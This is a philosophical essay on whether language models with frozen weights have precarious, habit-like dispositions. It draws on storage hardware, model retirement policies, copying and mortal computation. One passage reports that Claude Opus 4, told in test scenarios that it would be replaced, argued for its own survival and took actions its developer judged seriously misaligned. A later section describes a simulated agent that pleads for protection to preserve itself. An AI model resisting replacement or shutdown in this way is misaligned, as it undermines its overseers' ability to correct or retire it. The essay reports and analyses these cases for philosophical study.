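According to premise 3 of the frozen-weights argument, the parameter file persists unchanged whether or not anyone runs the network. Taken literally, this isn't true of any real file, because the weights are typically stored in a machine as electric charge, which leaks. A critic can therefore object that the argument compares an ideal file with a real cellist, and that a real file also needs constant work to last.

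### How a file lasts

Data centres commonly store files on solid-state drives, which use flash memory. Each flash cell stores data as an amount of trapped charge. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) describes how this charge leaks out while a drive sits idle. Reading the data also disturbs the cells slightly, which can cause errors after a great many reads.

The industry's standards body, JEDEC, requires a drive for personal computers to keep its data for a year without power at 30 °C, according to a presentation at the Flash Memory Summit (2012). IBM gives a minimum of three months at 40 °C for the drives that companies use. These limits apply to drives that have used up their rated life, so a newer drive should keep its data longer.

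While a drive has power, a small processor called the controller maintains the stored data, using methods listed in *Experimental Study on System-Level Performance Impact of Read Disturbance in Modern SSDs* (2026). The controller stores extra check bits so that it can correct a limited number of errors. If there are too many to correct, it tries reading the cells again. It also scans for errors and copies data to fresh cells when necessary, for instance after 400,000 reads of the same block. With these methods, drives meet a requirement of fewer than one unrecoverable error per 10¹⁵ bits read. GPT-3's weights would take up about 2.8 × 10¹² bits, so even at that limit an operator could expect to read the whole file about 360 times per error.

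Whole drives also fail, so operators keep copies on several drives and replace any that break. Suppose three drives each hold a copy of the file, and each has a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of failing each year. If nobody replaced a broken drive, the chance of losing all three copies would be about 0.6 per cent after ten years and 65 per cent after a century. If someone promptly replaces each broken drive and copies the file onto the new one, the file can outlast any number of drives.

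To run the model, the operator loads the weights into working memory, which is far less durable than long-term storage. *Experimental Characterization, Optimization, and Recovery of Data Retention Errors* (2018) reports that leakage destroys data in DRAM, the usual type, within milliseconds to seconds, compared with days to years for flash. *Refresh Triggered Computation* (Jafri, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) states that standard DRAM chips need a complete refresh every 64 milliseconds, or every 32 above 85 °C. At the 64-millisecond interval, the hardware renews every weight about sixteen times a second. It sends a refresh command every 7.8 microseconds, and each command restores the charge in several rows of cells.

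Bits can still flip from 0 to 1 or back. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) report that the processors that run large models store 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. They cite field studies in which an older generation of the memory in these processors averaged 35 errors per device per month, against 0.07 for ordinary server memory, although the machines and workloads differed.

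Some errors are too large for the hardware to correct. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 processors for 54 days, such errors interrupted the work 72 times, or once every 18 hours on average. At that rate, a machine with eight of the same processors would have one about every four years.

### What a flipped bit does

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured the effect of a single flipped bit on three language models, each with fewer than 9 billion parameters. In one set of trials, they used software to flip a random bit in a model's weights while the model was working on a problem. On a standard set of programming problems, average accuracy fell from 42.4 to 38.2 per cent when the flip happened as the model began to process the request. On a set of multiple-choice questions, it fell from 76.3 to 74.9 per cent. In practice, check bits would catch many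 such flips before they did any harm.

The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit flips, which averages don't show. Most flips change a number only slightly, but in a common format for storing weights, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Ko and colleagues found that a single flip of this kind, in a weight or an intermediate result, could make a small Llama model perform little better than guessing.

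Huang and colleagues also report a kind of self-correction, in which later calculations often reduce the error when a fault corrupts an intermediate result early in the network. This protects only the answer, although it looks a little like self-maintenance. A damaged weight stays damaged until the hardware corrects it or the operator reloads the file.

### From electricity to answers

The critic is right that the file needs maintenance to last. According to Solidigm, which makes solid-state drives, flash data last indefinitely only if the drive rewrites them often enough. But premise 3 can still hold if running the network does nothing to preserve the file.

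Di Paolo and Thompson's test for closure is to interfere with one process and see which others stop. In the diagram, each arrow means "enables".

```
electricity and repairs → drive upkeep → parameter file
electricity and repairs → memory refresh → working copy
parameter file → working copy → answers
```

| Interference | Parameter file | Working copy of the weights | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
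| The drive has no power for years | May decay | Lasts while its own machine runs | Continue until the machine restarts |
| Memory refresh stops | Unaffected | Soon decays | Stop |
| Nobody sends any requests | Unaffected | Unaffected | Stop |

The diagram shows no link from the answers back to the upkeep. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page partly confirms this for drives, describing maintenance that continues whether a drive is idle or in use.

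A file on a drive in a drawer does not fade in the same way as the cellist's skill, though it may seem to. Connecting the drive to power is enough to maintain the file, even if nobody runs the model, and running the model all day from another copy would not maintain it.

Barandiaran and Almendros similarly call the hardware's operations indifferent to the type of processing, "or even to the fact that no processing takes place". This is slightly too strong, because heavy processing heats the chips, and hot memory needs more frequent refreshing. Reading a flash block often enough also makes the controller copy its data to fresh cells, although this repairs damage caused by the reading itself. These effects would be much the same if the bits encoded photographs, so they do little to connect the hardware's upkeep to the network's dispositions.

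The closest case is Jafri and colleagues' design, in which running a neural network helps to preserve the working copy of its weights. Reading a row of DRAM restores its charge, just as refreshing it does. Convolutional neural networks, a type common in image recognition, read their weights from memory in a regular pattern, and the design times these reads to replace scheduled refreshes. Together with a second measure, which stops refreshing unused memory, this cut the energy spent on refreshing by 25 to 96 per cent across six networks.

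The weights don't depend on these regular reads, because ordinary refreshing preserves them when the reads stop. But an engineer could remove the ordinary refreshing. A language model that used all its weights for every token would then need to produce about sixteen tokens a second to read each weight within the 64-millisecond limit. If it paused for long, its working copy of the weights would decay. A model that used only some of its weights for each token could lose the others even while it ran.

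Such a machine would make dispositions in the working copy depend on exercise, as premise 1 requires. Building a computer this way would be strange, and the parameter file would still survive on its drive. But the example shows that this dependence is missing because of how engineers build computers, which they could change.

Ordinary memory also contains a loop. To refresh a cell, the hardware reads its charge and restores it, so the present charge helps to produce the next one. Check bits also let the bits in a block help restore one another. These dependencies resemble those in a glider, and a critic could reasonably say that they give stored data some processual fragility. But the network's answers play no part in the loop, so the loop doesn't make any of the network's dispositions depend on being exercised.

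### Self-manufacture

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) contrasts computers with organisms in a way that explains why running a program usually does not maintain the hardware it runs on. In a living cell, genes specify enzymes, and the cell needs enzymes to read its genes. The enzymes work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. The cell therefore has to read its genes to produce the machinery that reads them.

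Engineers design computers the other way round. They separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. (Some experimental hardware gives up this separation, to the point that nobody can copy its weights exactly.)

Jaeger argues that an algorithm can't expend energy to persist, and that it can be "stored, erased, and reloaded indefinitely without affecting its performance". The first claim is true only of an algorithm as an abstract procedure, and an abstract description of a cell expends no energy either. Storing and running a real program both take energy, so a fairer comparison is between a cell and a working computer. Jaeger's point about the reading machinery still holds in that comparison, because a cell's enzymes help to make more enzymes, whereas a chatbot's answers don't make processors.

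Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, and he cites systems whose operations rewrite their own rules. But he thinks a program would overcome the separation only if it generated its own hardware according to its own goals. This test is much stricter than premise 1, which requires only that exercising a disposition sustain it. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot would fail Jaeger's test, as would a network that kept learning on ordinary computers. His argument could therefore support step 6 without any premise about frozen weights, but only for someone who agrees that having norms requires self-manufacture.

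### Brains and hearts

The closure test may seem to hold networks to a stricter standard than brains. A brain depends on the heart, yet neurons don't repair heart muscle, and the heart can generate its own beat. If a brain can rely on an organ it doesn't maintain, it seems a network should be able to rely on a data centre.

Closure doesn't require every process to support every other process directly, so the support can travel round a longer loop:

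```
heart → blood supply → brain → breathing and eating → heart
```

A data centre's power supply does not depend on a model continuing to answer in the way that the heart depends on the brain to drive the muscles used in breathing. If the brain stops driving those muscles, the heart soon runs short of oxygen and stops.

A patient in intensive care is a harder case. A ventilator can breathe for her and a tube can feed her, so her brain may do much less than usual to maintain her heart. In that respect she resembles a model in a data centre. But if she plays the cello, her skill will fade while she can't play.

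Barandiaran and Almendros connect a person's psychological identity to activity-dependent plasticity, in which using the nervous system changes it. So even if the loop through the heart were broken, a brain would still differ from a network with frozen weights, because using a brain helps sustain what it can do.

The critic could argue instead that a network's activity can help keep it running through people, for example when a model earns the money for its own hosting. But that connection would depend on economic arrangements, since nothing in the hardware provides it.

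Hardware gives a deployed network thermodynamic fragility, because its charges leak and its parts wear out. Ordinary hardware doesn't supply the processual fragility that premise 1 needs. An enactivist who thinks that norms require both can therefore agree that servers are fragile without granting them norms. Premise 3 should still acknowledge the work that a file needs:

3. As long as someone maintains the parameter file, it persists unchanged whether or not anyone runs the network.

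This wording leaves open whether anyone would go on maintaining a file that nobody used.

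## Dependence on deployment and use

Companies do withdraw models that few people use. Critics of the frozen-weights argument can therefore object that a deployed model must be used to stay in service, much as a cellist must practice to keep her skill.

This reply is more plausible for the whole deployed system than for the parameter file alone. When a user writes to a chatbot, the operator's program puts standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the message. The model may also use tools such as a search engine, as well as notes from earlier conversations. The operator's staff keep all this working and customers pay for it, so the system would eventually stop if the customers left.

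### What a retirement ends

The critics are right that use affects how long a service lasts. OpenAI (2026) reported that by January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o in ChatGPT each day, and gave this as one reason for removing the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had earlier withdrawn GPT-4o around the release of GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying users said they preferred its warmth and needed more time to adjust. In May 2026 OpenAI again cited limited use when it announced that it would remove o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT.

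GPT-4o remained available to some users after 13 February. OpenAI let business and education customers keep it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Programmers could still reach it through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, which OpenAI planned to close to GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Even after a shutdown, some developers may be able to pay for dedicated machines that run the old model. For months, then, most ChatGPT users could not use GPT-4o although its weights were still in use elsewhere.

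Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explicitly separates ending a model's service from losing its weights. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. Requests to a retired model fail on the platforms Anthropic operates, while Amazon's and Google's services follow their own schedules. But in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic had promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make past models available again.

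Sonnet 4.5's file should therefore still exist after its service ends. A promise doesn't prove that a company has kept every file, and OpenAI's announcement about GPT-4o contains no similar promise. Still, premise 3 requires only that an owner can stop running a model and keep its file.

Use explains only some decisions to retire models. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, so it retires old ones to make room for new ones. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat site, and to programmers on request, partly because many users and researchers were fond of it.

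OpenAI's rules for fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further for their own purposes, come closer to making a model's survival depend on its use. Since July 2026, an organisation that has not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days cannot start new fine-tuning jobs. But its existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base model, and then they stop regardless of how much they are used.

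The critics can point out that Anthropic's promise to keep the files lasts only as long as the company, which needs customers. If people stopped using all of its models, the files might eventually be deleted. But a retired model brings in no money, so revenue from newer models pays to store its file. The file's survival therefore doesn't depend on the retired model exercising its own dispositions.

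Claude Opus 4's behaviour seems to have contributed more directly to Anthropic's policy of preserving model weights, including its own. One reason the company gives for the policy is how Claude models behaved in fictional test scenarios where it told them it was about to replace them. Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, and when the scenario left it no ethical way to preserve itself, it did things that Anthropic considered seriously misaligned. But the policy also covers publicly released models that never behaved this way. The effect of Opus 4's behaviour also depended on how people interpreted it, since Anthropic could have responded by deleting the model.

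Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that retiring language models is wrong because it is fully or partly irreversible. A preserved parameter file is only part of the system, because it doesn't include the system prompt, the tools, the saved notes or the people who used the model.

### Prompts, tools and notes

A system prompt is text that stays the same until someone edits it, whether or not anyone uses the chatbot. Tools vary more. Barandiaran and Almendros write that tools define the "bodies", interfaces and environments of agents built on language models. If a search engine changes the format of its results, an agent that relies on it may stop working properly. Using the agent may reveal the fault, but a programmer will usually have to fix it.

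Saved notes come closest to making the system's dispositions depend on use. Barandiaran and Almendros compare some of these memory stores to a notebook, whose entries stay whether or not anyone reads them. But suppose the store holds only 100 notes, and when it is full the program deletes the one the chatbot has gone longest without using. If the program adds five notes a day, an unused note will disappear within 20 days. Each time the chatbot calls Ana by name, it uses the note that contains her name. This protects the note from deletion, and the note makes the chatbot call her Ana the next time.

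This tendency lasts only if the system keeps exercising it, even though no weight ever changes. The pirate talk also survives only while the chatbot keeps producing it, but this tendency carries over from one conversation to the next. The narrower premise 2 doesn't cover such a case, so whether anything in a deployed system is precarious also depends on how its designers built the parts around the network.

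### Does the larger system maintain itself?

Some writers include far more than notes and tools in the system. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) endorse a distinction between two senses of embodiment from Simon McGregor's *Is ChatGPT Really Disembodied?* A system is embodied in the first sense if it has a tangible body, and in the second if it interacts physically with any part of the universe. Language models are embodied in the second sense because their operation changes screens, machines and people.

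McGregor's second sense corrects the idea that a chatbot is a pure abstraction, but it doesn't specify what keeps a system going. A stone also interacts with the universe, and it does nothing to maintain itself. All of ChatGPT's interactions depend on machines that engineers maintain.

Kulveit and his co-authors describe a more specific loop. They draw on active inference, a theory on which a living system constantly reduces the difference between what it predicts and what it senses, either by revising its predictions or by acting on the world. They argue that a language model's outputs are also actions. People publish the text, carry out the model's plans, feed its answers into other software and change their minds because of what they read. Some of these effects end up in the text that developers use to train later models.

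In 2023 they judged that this loop was still open, or at least very slow, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year. They expected it to tighten in three ways. A model's published text could enter the next model's training data, developers could fine-tune later versions on users' conversations, or a model could update its weights continuously as people used it. The first two could happen even if every deployed model's weights stayed frozen.

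Suppose a model overuses the word "tapestry". Its text spreads across the web, and the next model learns from that text and uses the word often too. The tendency has then lasted partly because the first model acted on it. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o's warmth, since OpenAI says that feedback from users who liked it directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

A series of models could have something like a habit even if no single model did. GPT-4o's weights would have made it just as warm if OpenAI had made its successors cold. The series doesn't maintain itself in any strong sense either, because developers choose the data and retrain the models. If generated text reached the training data without anyone selecting it, the models' output would do more to preserve the tendency, but developers would still have to run the training.

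Barandiaran and Almendros include even more, regarding human and planetary life as part of what makes a language model what it is, rather than just the setting in which it operates. They write that "No LLM is an island", because a model consists partly of other people's writing, depends on poorly paid workers who curate its data and check its answers, and needs large amounts of energy and materials.

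Much of this larger system does maintain itself, since people grow food, raise children and repair power stations. But Di Paolo and Thompson's interference test shows that the dependence is mostly one-way. A model stops without workers and electricity, while people and ecosystems would carry on without any particular model. Most people who used GPT-4o, for example, had stopped before OpenAI removed it.

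A model and its users could come to depend on each other. A hospital might rely on a model so heavily that it would have to close without it, and the hospital's fees might pay for the model. The hospital and the model could then form a self-maintaining system. But being part of this system wouldn't make the model's dispositions into habits. Tooth enamel, for example, helps to keep an animal alive, since an animal that can't chew may starve, but chewing doesn't build enamel and slowly wears it away.

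Puzio (2025), in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, gives a different reason to look at the wider system. She treats agency as arising in a network of workers, companies, machines and natural processes, and rejects the usual focus on the properties of individuals. On this approach, a language model might take part in agency without maintaining itself. That would challenge the enactive definition of an agent, but it wouldn't show that using a model sustains its dispositions.

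### A model that pays for its own hosting

In the critics' hardest case, the owner has no discretion. A model with frozen weights would translate contracts for paying customers. Hosting would cost $2,000 a month, and a program would pay the bill automatically from an account containing the model's earnings. If the account were ever empty, another program would delete the only copy of the weights. The account holds $6,000 when the customers stop coming.

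| Months without work | Money left | Skill at translating contracts | Tendency to say "chess" after "Elephants don't play" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $6,000 | Full | Full |
| 1 | $4,000 | Full | Full |
| 2 | $2,000 | Full | Full |
| 3 | $0 | Gone | Gone |

Premise 3 is still true of this model, since it requires only that the file persist as long as someone maintains it. But the argument now fails at step 4, the claim that the network's dispositions do not depend on their exercise. This model's dispositions do, because the maintenance stops if the model stops earning money. The revised first premise doesn't help much. It is about dispositions "fading", and these vanish all at once, but a defender who relied on that difference would be resting the whole argument on one word.

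A better answer separates two ways of depending on exercise. A disposition depends on exercise for its *existence* if it will be gone once the exercise stops. It depends on exercise for its *form* if exercising it helps make it as strong and detailed as it is. The translator's dispositions depend on exercise only for their existence. After a million contracts, it translates exactly as it did on the first day. Even if every customer wants Spanish, its skill in Spanish and French stays the same. Its tendency to say "chess" earns no money, yet lasts as long as its skill with contracts.

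Climbing can help preserve a cellist's skill, but only by acting on the muscles she plays with. The translation model's earnings have no such connection to its particular dispositions, because the same payments would preserve any other file of the same size, such as a photo collection.

| | Lost if use stops? | Shaped by use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model in ordinary deployment | No, if its owner keeps the file | No |
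| Model that pays for its hosting | Yes | No |
| Model that edits its own weights | No, if its owner keeps the file | Yes |
| Cellist's skill | Yes, eventually | Yes |

The enactive account of habit requires both kinds of dependence, because Egbert and Barandiaran define a habit as something that repetition both strengthens and helps to sustain. Barandiaran and Almendros also write that we "shape ourselves as behaving systems by acting". A meadow trail depends on use in both ways, because walkers keep it open and gradually shape its course. A toll road depends on walkers' fees for its upkeep, and its owner may close it if they stay away, but walking on it doesn't change its route.

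The frozen-weights argument can survive the translator if its conclusion is narrower:

4. So those dispositions do not depend on exercise for their form, and they are not precarious in the way that habits are.

A critic might object that bacteria don't meet this standard, even though enactivists regard the cell as their clearest example of a precarious system. A bacterium's tendency to swim towards sugar need not improve with swimming. The cell is precarious because it starves if it fails to find food. If it is enough that the bacterium's existence depends on what it does, it is hard to see why the same kind of dependence isn't enough for the translator.

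One difference is who does the maintenance. The bacterium uses sugar to rebuild its own parts, including the ones it swims with, whereas the translator's earnings go to a company whose staff and machines maintain the weights. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a patient in the care of a nurse. The nurse's work serves the patient's needs, but it isn't the patient's action. The translator is more active than that patient because its work pays for its upkeep, but it does none of the upkeep itself.

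The critic can change the example again so that the model also rents its own servers, orders replacement drives and checks its weights file for errors. It would then be hard to deny that the whole system helps to maintain itself. Enactivists could accept that a network with frozen weights might be part of a precarious system, but its skill at translating contracts still wouldn't be a habit, because translating would do nothing to shape that skill.

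This matters for step 6, the claim that a deployed network has no norms of its own. If norms require only that a system's existence depend on what it does, the self-funding model is a possible counterexample. In the original story, though, the model's need to earn money is imposed from outside, like the simulated power supply in DECIDE-SIM. A bacterium needs food whatever anyone else decides, but the hosting company could waive the model's bill, and the model would then survive without earning anything.

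## Copies, checkpoints and networks whose weights change

The translation model that pays for its own hosting was at risk only because only one copy of its weights existed. If there had been a second copy on another drive, someone could have restarted the model after any bankruptcy. Some writers think the possibility of restarting a network from a copy matters more than whether its weights change in use. If they are right, a network that learned constantly would still not be precarious, and the claim that neural networks *cannot* be precarious might hold for every program on an ordinary computer.

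### Fixed weights and copyable weights

Current language models have weights that stay fixed in use, and their owners can copy those weights exactly. A system can have either of these properties without the other.

| | Exact copying is possible | Exact copying is not possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State stays fixed in use | Deployed language model | Analogue device with fixed weights that nobody can read out |
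| State changes in use | Continual learner with checkpoints | Organism |

A continual learner is a network that keeps updating its weights while people use it. If its operator saves a checkpoint every night, a skill it loses on Tuesday afternoon is still in Monday night's checkpoint.

The analogue device stores each weight as a physical quantity, such as the resistance of a tiny component, that can't be measured from outside. If the device breaks, its exact weights are lost permanently, but running it does nothing to preserve them. The device is therefore irreplaceable without being precarious, as a Ming vase is.

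The frozen-weights argument is about whether a system's state changes in use, so it would apply to the language model and the analogue device but not to the continual learner. An argument from copying would also apply to the language model, but it would include the continual learner and exclude the analogue device. Whether a system can be copied does not neatly separate digital machines from analogue ones, because an engineer could build a digital chip whose memory no outside connection can read.

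### Can a virtual agent die?

Froese argued in 2017 that virtual agents are immortal. He thinks a virtual agent is nothing more than its organisation at a given moment. He compares it to a logical OR, which gives "true" when at least one of its inputs is true and is the same operation whether a laptop performs it or someone works it out on paper. Smashing the computer ends one realisation of the agent, but an identical copy is the same agent again, whereas an organism can't return like this. Froese concludes that a system is precarious only if it can disintegrate irrevocably.

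This adds a condition to Di Paolo's definition, which concerns whether a system's processes would run down, not whether anyone could restart them.

Gershenson (2009), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, had already asked whether a living system has died if we could make it again with the same organisation. He treats life as a form of organisation and death as its loss. An animal put in a blender leaves all its molecules behind but loses its organisation. When a digital organism dies, the only physical change is in the contents of a computer's memory. Froese quotes him as answering that the system has died, because the particular instance is lost even if the organism, artificial or natural, is easy to replace.

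Froese accepts this answer for real organisms. No description captures everything about a physical being, so making another that fits the description doesn't bring the original back. In his view, a virtual agent has nothing beyond its description, and therefore no particular instance to lose.

Whether he is right depends on what "virtual agent" refers to. An abstract organisation can't die, but a running program has its own history. Suppose an operator copies Ana's conversation with the pirate chatbot to a second machine, and Ana then tells one of the pirates that she is moving to Lisbon. Only that one can use the fact, so the two can't be a single agent. If the operator deletes it, the other won't have what it learned.

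Froese could reply that a copy made just before the deletion would have preserved the weights. That is true, but their survival then depends on whether anyone actually made the copy. Nobody could recover a lost file by guessing, because the number of possible files the size of GPT-3's has roughly 840 billion digits. Repeating the training might not reproduce it either, since tiny rounding differences can grow. Froese would say that the agent's identity survives even while nothing realises it, but it then survives only as a possibility, as does the exact arrangement of a dead cellist's atoms.

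Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, proposes testing whether an outside party could exempt an agent from its end by resetting it, returning it to an earlier state or copying it. If so, the agent's death is only imposed, even if the rules of a simulation make that death permanent. This test doesn't rely on abstract identities.

Liu also ran experiments on whether irreversible loss changes behaviour. In a game that depended on trust, learning agents reached an investment rate of about 0.95 when nobody could take back a commitment, and about 0.05 when a player could undo one. In another experiment, agents watched others die and leave something for their successors. They learned the pattern equally well whether or not copying could preserve their own state. But they made sacrifices to provide for a successor at a rate of about 0.95 when they faced permanent loss themselves, compared with 0.05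 when copying protected them.

These large differences don't show that irrevocability in Liu's sense matters. The agents were simple learning programs on ordinary computers, so an experimenter could have restored any of them, including those that faced "permanent" loss, and they were all exempt by Liu's own test. The differences came from what could be undone within the simulation, and agents on a computer with no backup would presumably have behaved the same way.

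### An organism with a backup

Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that can record every molecule of a bacterium and later assemble an identical one. The original bacterium's enzymes still break down, its membrane still needs repair, and it still starves without sugar, so by Di Paolo's definition it is as precarious as before.

If precariousness also required irrevocability, and the duplicate counted as the same bacterium, the original would stop being precarious when the machine was switched on. On the enactive account of norms, sugar would then stop being good for it, even though nothing inside the cell had changed. Enactivists can hardly accept that, because they hold that a system's norms come from its own organisation.

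Froese's distinction between a being and its description suggests that the duplicate would be a new individual and the original would still be lost for ever. The bacterium would therefore still be precarious, but this also strengthens Gershenson's reply. If an exact copy of a bacterium is a new individual, we need a reason to think that a restarted program isn't. Froese's reason is that a program has nothing beyond its organisation, which is true of the abstract program but not of the one using electricity in a data centre.

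An enactivist might instead deny that such a machine is possible. Gershenson points out that clones can develop different organisations, so copying the genes wouldn't be enough. Quantum physics also forbids a device that perfectly copies any unknown quantum state. But a duplicate bacterium might swim and feed just as well without matching the original in every quantum detail. It would also be odd if whether a bacterium has norms depended on a theorem about copying. Liu concedes that no behavioural experiment can settle whether finitude is part of what humans are or just something nobody happens to be able to spare us.

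Premise 1 concerns what prevents a loss, while irrevocability concerns whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a cellist stopped playing for years and her skill faded. A clinic might then restore her hands and brain from an earlier backup, but she would still have lost the skill in the meantime, and she would start losing it again unless she played. The same distinction applies to restoring a paused or deleted chatbot persona from a log.

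The permanence of death may still matter to people. A climber who knew that a clinic could rebuild her might take more risks, and her friends might grieve less if she died. But these effects depend on knowing about the backup, which a bacterium can't do, so they can't explain why sugar is good for it.

Froese seems to have changed his view of language models since 2017, when he held that only a real organism could be genuinely concerned with anything. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered* (2026), he proposes that we must recognise these models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker because of their competence, with a form of embodiment that technology provides. If sense-making requires a loss that nobody can undo, this proposal is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument. Separating sense-making from precariousness would be one way to do so.

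### Weights that change during use

If irrevocability isn't required, a continual learner with checkpoints might be precarious. Whether it is depends on how its weights change.

*Titans* (2025), by the Google researchers Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni, describes a network that updates some of its weights as it reads. Most of the network stays fixed after training, but it contains a smaller network that serves as a memory. For each token, the program calculates a key and a value, much as attention does, and the memory learns to produce the value when given the key. Its error is

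ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

where k is the key, v is the value and M(k) is what the memory currently produces. Two updates follow:

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ

M ← (1 − α)M + S

In the second line, M is the memory's weights. S is a running total of recent corrections, so a surprising passage keeps affecting the weights for a while. θ sets the size of each new correction, η sets how slowly old corrections fade, and α is the share of the old weights that the memory discards at each step. The network calculates θ, η and α from the text it is reading. Apart from S and the forgetting term, this is the rule developers use in ordinary training, applied while the model is in use.

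A memory with a single weight, m, shows the effect. The numbers are invented. Let the key and the value both be 1, and set η to 0, θ to 0.1 and α to 0.05. Each time the text contains this pair, m changes to

0.95m + 0.2(1 − m)

and it settles at 0.8. On unrelated text there is no correction for this weight, so it loses 5 per cent with each token. After 20 such tokens it has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.29.

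This weight fades without renewal, as the weights of Egbert and Barandiaran's robot do. But the robot renews its tendency to drive towards the lamp by driving towards the lamp, whereas any text containing the pair renews this weight. If Ana keeps pasting in "Elephants don't play chess", the memory will keep the link between the words even if the network never produces the phrase. If she pastes in "Elephants don't play draughts", the memory will learn that just as readily. Because the renewal comes from what Ana pastes in, we wouldn't say that the network maintains the link itself.

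A network can therefore change through use without maintaining itself. The self-editing model described earlier changed its weights but kept the improvements whether or not it used them. A continual learner may lose old skills as it acquires new ones, but this decay does not involve self-maintenance either.

A *Titans*-style network that read its own output could maintain a disposition by acting on it. Saying "chess" would renew the link that made it more likely to say "chess" the next time the subject came up. If the link faded when the network stopped saying it, the disposition would meet premise 1, and it would be in the weights rather than the context. The update rule allows this result but doesn't guarantee it, because the network might set α close to 0 and keep the link without using it. Saving M and S every night wouldn't stop the link from fading during the day.

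### Continual learning and consciousness

Static weights also matter to an argument about consciousness. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that deployed language models are not conscious, and that theories based on continual learning avoid the problem that rules the models out. The argument relies on what scientists could test:

1. A model with frozen weights always gives the same probabilities for the same text, so in principle a giant lookup table could reproduce its behaviour exactly.
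2. Scientists infer whether a system is conscious from its behaviour, and they would have the same behavioural evidence about the model and the table.
3. Suppose a theory counts the model as conscious but not the table. Swapping one for the other changes what the theory predicts and leaves the evidence as it was, which Hoel counts as falsifying the theory.
4. Suppose a theory counts both as conscious. It must then rest on behaviour alone, so behavioural evidence could never conflict with it, and it gives scientists no real information.
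5. So no theory that is both testable and informative could count the model as conscious.

For GPT-3, the table would need around 10⁹⁶²⁸ rows, one for every text that fits in the model's context. The argument requires only that such a table be possible, though Hoel suggests that researchers might be able to convert a small enough model into one.

A fixed table can't replace a system that learns, because such a system may later answer the same question differently. A chatbot that picks up a user's name from her message isn't learning in this sense. Hoel regards the conversation as an external memory, since the model would give the same probabilities whenever it received the same conversation.

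A critic could reject step 3 by arguing that a system's inner workings are also evidence. We might have good reason to think that looking up a row can't produce experience, even when the answers are perfect. In Hoel's framework, theories make predictions from facts about inner workings, and the evidence for consciousness comes from behaviour and reports. Someone who doesn't accept that division needn't accept the disproof.

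Even if Hoel's argument succeeds, a system can have either continual learning or precariousness without the other. A network that learned every day and never forgot anything would meet Hoel's condition, but none of its dispositions would depend on being exercised. The pirate persona in a sliding context window does depend on being exercised, but Hoel would regard the model behind it as static. He also presents continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so adding a small learning module to a language model might not make it conscious of its conversations.

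The line between learning and external memory is also less sharp in a digital computer than this suggests. A digital learner's present weights can be calculated from its starting weights, everything it has read and any random numbers it used. Someone could in principle store that history and rerun the update rule on it before each answer, much as a program passes the whole conversation to a chatbot. Hoel rules out a table that takes the history as part of its input, because the system it was meant to replace receives a different kind of input. But he grants that his results do not exclude every possible substitute for a learning system. He suggests going further with "mortal learning", in which the changes that an input causes would not depend on reading and writing a static memory. A network on an ordinary computer wouldn't qualify, even if its weights changed.

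### Mortal computation

Hoel's phrase adapts "mortal computation", an idea that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Engineers design digital computers so that every machine runs a program in the same way. A network's weights are immortal in Hinton's sense because they can be moved to new hardware when the old hardware fails.

Hinton suggested giving up the ability to run the same weights on different hardware, to save energy and manufacturing costs. Cheap analogue components would differ unpredictably from one device to the next, and each device would learn to use its own quirks. Its weights would be useless in any other device, so what it had learned would be lost when the device failed. Distillation, which resembles teaching more than copying, could preserve some of its abilities by training a new device on the old one's answers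 until it gave similar ones.

Mortal computation makes the loss of a network's exact weights irrevocable, but it doesn't make the network depend on being exercised. A mortal device that had stopped learning would be the analogue device in the table, but one that kept learning could be different. Analogue components tend to drift, and if learning during use corrected the drift, exercising the device would help preserve its abilities. The device would then have something like the processual fragility of a habit, and a physical reason for its dispositions to fade.

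Other researchers have since widened the idea. Chen and Chen cite work by Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston that links an agent's persistence to the hardware it runs on. They also cite Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, who distinguish two ways an artificial agent's run can end. After an ordinary ending, the agent and its surroundings reset and another attempt begins, whereas no outside reset restores the agent after a mortal ending. Mortal computation is still mainly a research programme, though, and deployed large language models run on digital processors.

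### An agent with health to lose

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* classifies other people's systems and also describes a mortal agent that Chen and Chen built in simulation. The agent learns how to talk to people who can protect it.

The agent starts with 350 units of health, which can fall but never rise. In each encounter, a scripted partner makes a request, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can refuse in silence, refuse and plead for protection, answer and plead, or answer and propose an exchange. If the partner responds by protecting the agent, the agent avoids the encounter's damage. At full health, answering removes about 1.75 units and an unprotected encounter removes about 4. These losses grow as health falls, nearly doubling close to zero, and the agent's life ends at zero.

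The agent learns from each encounter while it is in use. With a partner it has never met, its estimate of the chance that a given kind of reply will win protection averages

(1 + P) / (2 + P + N)

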